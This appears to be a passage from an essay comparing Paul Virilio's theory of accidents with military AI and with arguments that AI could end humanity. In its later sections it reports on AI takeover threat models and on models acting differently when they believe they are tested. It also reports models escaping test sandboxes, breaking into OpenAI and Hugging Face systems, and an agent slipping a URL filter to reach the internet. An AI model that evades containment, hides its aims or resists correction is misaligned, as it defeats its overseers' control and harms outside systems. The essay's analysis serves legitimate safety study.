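The main objection to describing military AI in Virilio's terms is that calling the result an accident makes it sound as if nobody decided anything, even though commanders set the acceptable error rate, governments choose the war and suppliers sell the system. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays on AI and war, provides material on both sides. Its introduction quotes Virilio on ships and shipwrecks and applies the idea to the unintended consequences of complex AI systems. It uses his claim about specific accidents but not his idea of the integral accident.

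Marijn Hoijtink, one of the contributors, shows how such a claim can serve as an excuse. She argues that armed forces have come to treat failure as necessary for progress, so they can answer any criticism by citing lessons learned or the promise of the next experiment. She is not writing about Virilio, but a supplier could easily use his aphorism in the same way, arguing that every weapon brings its accident and that a bombed apartment block is therefore an expected part of innovation.

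Virilio, who blamed NASA for overconfidence after the loss of Challenger, would have rejected this use of his idea. If collisions are part of the railway from the start, then the people who build and approve it are responsible for them, as well as the driver. Applied to weapons, this moves responsibility upwards, from an officer given twenty seconds to whoever decided that was enough. This is a good use of the idea, but Virilio obscured it by saying that software decides wars.

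Ingvild Bode, another contributor, specifies more exactly what someone needs in order to answer for an AI system's decisions: the authority to overrule it, enough information, the ability to deliberate, and time. The officers Abraham interviewed could reject a name, but they said they had little of the rest. Virilio's theory of speed covers only the need for time. More time would not have helped an officer who could not see why the system had marked a man. Jon Lindsay, also a contributor, argues that the worst horrors of AI in war will come less from misaligned machines than from the anger, fear and ambition of the people who use them.

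### Technophobia and moral experience

Douglas Kellner accuses Virilio of technophobia, arguing that his preoccupation with the destructive side of technology leads him to overlook its benefits and democratic uses. The criticism applies to weapons too. Automated air defence killed two British airmen in 2003, but similar systems have also shot down missiles heading for cities, reacting faster than any human gunner could. Deciding whether to keep such a system requires an account of both kinds of event.

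The charge goes too far if it means that Virilio wanted to abolish machines. Frieze's *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration* says that, at his best, he avoided both nostalgia for the old world and enthusiasm for everything new. When Armitage asked about opposing military technology, Virilio answered, "Resistance is always possible!" He called for a democratic "technological culture", and complained that even defence ministers lacked one. This was sensible advice, because a minister would struggle to decide how high an error rate to accept without knowing what an error rate is.

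Kuntsman (2019), in *Virilio’s Notions of Dromology, Civilianisation of Military Technologies, and the Information Bomb*, objects that Virilio's account of speed does not apply to everyone equally. "Whose time is accelerating?" Kuntsman asks, and points to "the slow violence of both acceleration and timelessness" in an age of insecure work and mass imprisonment. The same question applies to drones. A strike may take seconds for its operators, but people in Waziristan, in northern Pakistan, lived for years under aircraft that might attack at any moment. Virilio wrote a lot about how fast weapons move but little about this kind of waiting. Crogan observes that the animations Scharre used to present his robot swarms also left out people on the ground, showing no villages, farmers or wedding parties.

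David Hill replies to the charge of pessimism by reading Virilio's work as an account of what it is like to be morally responsible for others in a world that moves too fast. On this reading, a gloomy passage about automated war need not be a forecast, and a war in which people kept control would not refute it. Hill's approach suits the testimony from Gaza, where one of the officers Abraham quotes said that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Virilio's remark about war without morally responsible people is false as a description of how armies work, since someone had assigned that officer his task and set the rules. It is much closer to the truth about how the work felt to him, although he could still have refused to approve a name.

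## How does it differ from the argument that AI could end humanity?

Some researchers fear that AI could do worse than any of these accidents and wars and end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named dangers of this size "existential risks" in 2002. By his definition, which Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), such a risk "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. A plague that killed everyone would meet the first condition, and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might meet the second, even if billions of people lived under it.

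The worry about machines taking over is much older, and Kasirzadeh traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Bostrom and others turned it into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI that is more capable than they are.
2. Its goals may differ from ours, because a system can be highly intelligent and still pursue almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Whatever its goal, it would usually do better by staying switched on, gathering resources and removing obstacles, including people (instrumental convergence).
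4. So it could disempower or kill us.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. Even without any hostility toward people, it would have reason to harm them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paper clips. The argument is weakest on goals, since showing that a very capable AI *could* have dangerous goals doesn't show that it probably would. Virilio made a similar mistake when he inferred that accidents were certain because they were possible. Bostrom's successors have at least tried to fill the gap by studying how training gives AI systems their goals and how often those goals turn out wrong.

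### Everywhere, or for good

Bashir's Fortune article cites Virilio alongside Bill Gates, who said in September 2026 that AI is "powerful enough to drive events that can cause a billion deaths". That would be the worst catastrophe in history, but more than seven billion people would survive it, so by Bostrom's definition it would be existential only if they could never recover. None of the writers who apply Virilio to AI works through such differences in cause, scale, likelihood and remedy.

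Virilio's accident requires connections through which a fault can spread, but no part of the system needs to have a goal, so a power grid with no AI could have an integral accident. Bostrom's catastrophe requires a system that pursues a goal, and connections matter mainly because the system can use them. An AI on one well-guarded computer couldn't cause an integral accident, but it would still worry Bostrom because it might persuade a guard to connect it. The two causes can also combine. Thousands of copies of one misaligned model would share its goals, which would be an extremely severe correlated failure.

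Virilio judges the scale of an accident by how far it reaches at one time, whereas Bostrom judges a catastrophe by whether humanity can ever recover. A computer fault that stopped every bank in the world for a day would be an integral accident but not an existential catastrophe. The reverse would be true if people died out over two centuries because they had too few children.

People who write about existential risk often estimate its probability. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. He gave a 65 percent chance that people could build AI able to plan and act strategically, and an 80 percent chance that they would have strong reasons to do so. He gave a 40 percent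 chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and a 65 percent chance that some of these systems would seek power and do great damage. He gave a 40 percent chance that they would disempower humanity, and a 95 percent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

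Such figures are judgements, and small changes in them can greatly alter the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points takes the overall probability from 5 percent to 12. Kasirzadeh warns that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. Still, a critic can pick out a figure that seems too high and explain why. Virilio gave no figures, and he wavered between calling the accident inevitable and calling it possible.

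The remedies differ too. Virilio wanted people to study accidents, and Loeb's Real Life essay quotes his call to "examine the hidden face" of new technologies. Bostrom's successors want to align AI, which means giving it goals that people would accept, and many also want to limit its development. They can study only smaller failures and simulated ones, because nobody would survive to study the accident itself.

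### Shipwreck and mutiny

Virilio's list of accidents has wrecks, derailments and crashes, but no mutinies, although ships made those possible too. The argument that AI could end humanity concerns something closer to mutiny, in which AI acts against the people in charge of it. This calls for different precautions. A captain worried about rocks can post more lookouts, but in a mutiny the lookouts may be among the mutineers, who can also wait until the officers are asleep.

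A misaligned AI that plans, conceals its aims or resists correction would actively work against its safeguards rather than defeat them only by chance. Suppose a building has a thousand doors and one of them is unlocked. A gust of wind that pushes on a single door at random will get in one time in a thousand, but a burglar who tries every handle will always get in. Engineers who measure how often a safeguard fails by chance therefore learn little about how well it will hold against a system that looks for its weaknesses. If the system also conceals its aims, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote that it was in a test.

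OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real case of such searching. In 2026 the company tested its models' hacking skills with some safeguards lowered. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This falls well short of rebellion, since hacking was their task, but it also differs from a train derailment because the models went looking for other systems to break into.

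Virilio wrote for most of his life about human enemies who used machines. Even when he blurred the line between accident and attack, he assumed that any attacker was a person. He has no account of a technology that works against its makers.

A defender of Virilio could reply that such a system is still an unintended product of its invention. Nobody at an AI company wants a model that deceives its users, so a deceptive model is a specific accident of AI, and the company is responsible for it as the railway is for collisions. This is right about where the system comes from and who should answer for it, but it doesn't explain the system's behaviour. A wrecked train doesn't resist being cleared away, and Virilio's theory gives no reason why an AI would resist being corrected or switched off. Instrumental convergence does give one, because either would stop the AI from reaching its original goal.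 The reply also doesn't explain why an AI with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning, when a train becomes safer with better brakes.

### A slow collapse

The closest match to Virilio in the literature on existential risk is the accumulative hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh defends and which involves no such opponent. On this hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long time, until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, writes of catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

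The harms Kasirzadeh has in mind are biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, a lack of accountability, and damage to political and economic stability. Researchers usually treat these as ethical issues, separate from existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social harms, were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks the separation is a mistake. Loeb's list of possible AI accidents overlaps with her list of harms, but Kasirzadeh also explains how they could combine.

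A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a society can survive any shock of up to 100 units. Each year, damage from AI lowers this limit by 5 and repairs raise it by 3. After thirty years the limit is 40, and a shock of 50, which the society would once have survived, destroys it. If repairs had raised the limit by 5 a year, the society would have survived the same shock. Much therefore depends on whether institutions can repair the damage as quickly as AI causes it.

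Kasirzadeh reaches this view through systems analysis, not through Virilio, but it resembles his idea of accidents that set off further accidents. Both depend on the links between failures, and neither needs a superintelligent machine. They disagree about time, since Virilio called the accident "the event of speed" in his VICE interview, whereas Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases. The collapse she describes could take decades to arrive, and people would have plenty of time to think about it, as they have had with climate change.

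The claim that society could never recover is the hardest part to defend. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, yet towns and kingdoms survived it. Kasirzadeh would need to show why a society weakened by AI could not rebuild, and she leaves open how high the critical threshold is. In the model above, better repairs would have prevented the collapse even if nobody could have prevented the final shock. A defender of the decisive view might still call that shock the decisive event and everything before it background, but that seems to me a disagreement about labels.

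### Does safety make the fall worse?

An obituary in Radical Philosophy, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, attributes to Virilio, in its own words, the idea that people keep producing new accidents while they avoid old ones. One good example is CrowdStrike's software, which crashed computers it was there to protect.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, reach a more alarming conclusion. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would fall from a greater height. Their argument treats AI safety as a kind of chalk:

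1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

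If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false. Their claim also differs from the one in the obituary. CrowdStrike's software introduced a new kind of accident, while a climber's chalk leads to the same kind of fall from higher up. A levee can work like chalk. It stops small floods, which encourages people to build behind it, so more of them lose their homes when a large flood comes over the top.

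Optimists deny that failure is certain. If the chance of failure were 1 percent this year and halved every year, the chance of AI ever failing would be only about 2 percent. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, so the chance can't keep falling towards zero. They add that safety, unlike destruction, needs precision. If the yearly chance stayed at even 0.1 percent, failure would become almost certain given enough time.

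The best objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet can get up and start again. If companies went on building more powerful AI after an early disaster, withholding safety measures would add that disaster without preventing a larger one later. An early failure would then not guarantee a better outcome, contrary to the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues call replies that consider what happens after the first failure "holism". They say that holists reject the third premise, but a holist can accept it and still deny the second. The argument works only if an early failure would make people stop or teach them something they couldn't learn with less harm. Some safety measures also don't resemble chalk. An enforced limit on how powerful AI may become would be like keeping the climber near the ground.

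### Few direct comparisons

Scholars have hardly compared Virilio with existential-risk thinking directly. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), criticises Bostrom from within continental philosophy, the tradition closest to Virilio, but never mentions Virilio. They complain that nobody who studies existential risk asks what "existential" means. For existentialists such as Simone de Beauvoir, human existence is mortal, embodied and bound up with other people. Schuster and Woods accuse Bostrom of wanting to escape this condition through superintelligence, so that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". This is partly a play on words, since someone can be content to stay human and still fear extinction. In an essay for CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg, Schuster grants that the risks Bostrom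 lists need urgent study.

Their discussion of Hans Jonas comes closer to Virilio, who said he agreed with Jonas. Jonas held that people must not endanger humanity's continued existence, but he recognised no duty to perfect humanity. Jonas could therefore accept the part of Bostrom's definition about extinction and reject the part about unfulfilled potential. Virilio, who distrusted the promises of progress, would probably have done the same.

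Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), draws on Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders instead of Virilio. Hecker argues that existential-risk research turns the future of humanity into a "technological optimisation problem", in which people picture the future only in terms of what technology makes possible. Virilio made a similar objection to the precautionary principle.

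*Miedo y riesgo tecnológico en el catastrofismo filosófico* (Zapata Clavería, 2018) offers the nearest scholarly comparison, examining what Virilio and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought about fear of technology. Dupuy is not part of Bostrom's school, but his idea of inevitability is useful here. He recommends treating a future catastrophe as fated, because people act only on dangers they really believe in. If they then prevent it, the prediction turns out false, but it has served its purpose by leading them to act. One could read Virilio's talk of inevitable accidents in this way, though it was Dupuy who worked the idea out.

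### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information and had routed its traffic to an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), on 20 September the agent found a gap in the filter that handles website addresses and reached a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

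The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced work. OpenAI also now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Virilio worried that fast systems leave people no time to intervene, and the cutoff restores some of that time. But the 35 seconds begin only when the order comes, and in September five days passed between the incident and the wider halt.

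The accident did come first, and it exposed a mistaken assumption in OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, could continue. The company admitted that it would be hard to make such documents as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

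An earlier pause had also followed an accident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous hacking. The company was therefore responding to a forecast as well as to harm already done.

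Neither pause was binding on anyone else. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has since called for collective action by AI companies and for government measures to set the pace. Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

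These events can't settle whether a catastrophe is inevitable. They show that accidents are possible, which nobody doubted, and there is no record of any worse accident the pause may have prevented. They do offer some evidence of how people respond to a small failure. OpenAI repaired the gap, resumed training, and said it expected to pause again. Railway engineers learned from collisions in much the same way, but only because each collision left most of the railway intact. Nobody died in the OpenAI incidents, so they fell far short of what Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure. By their reasoning, the September pause was mostly a safety aid for training, since it did not limit how powerful the next model could be.
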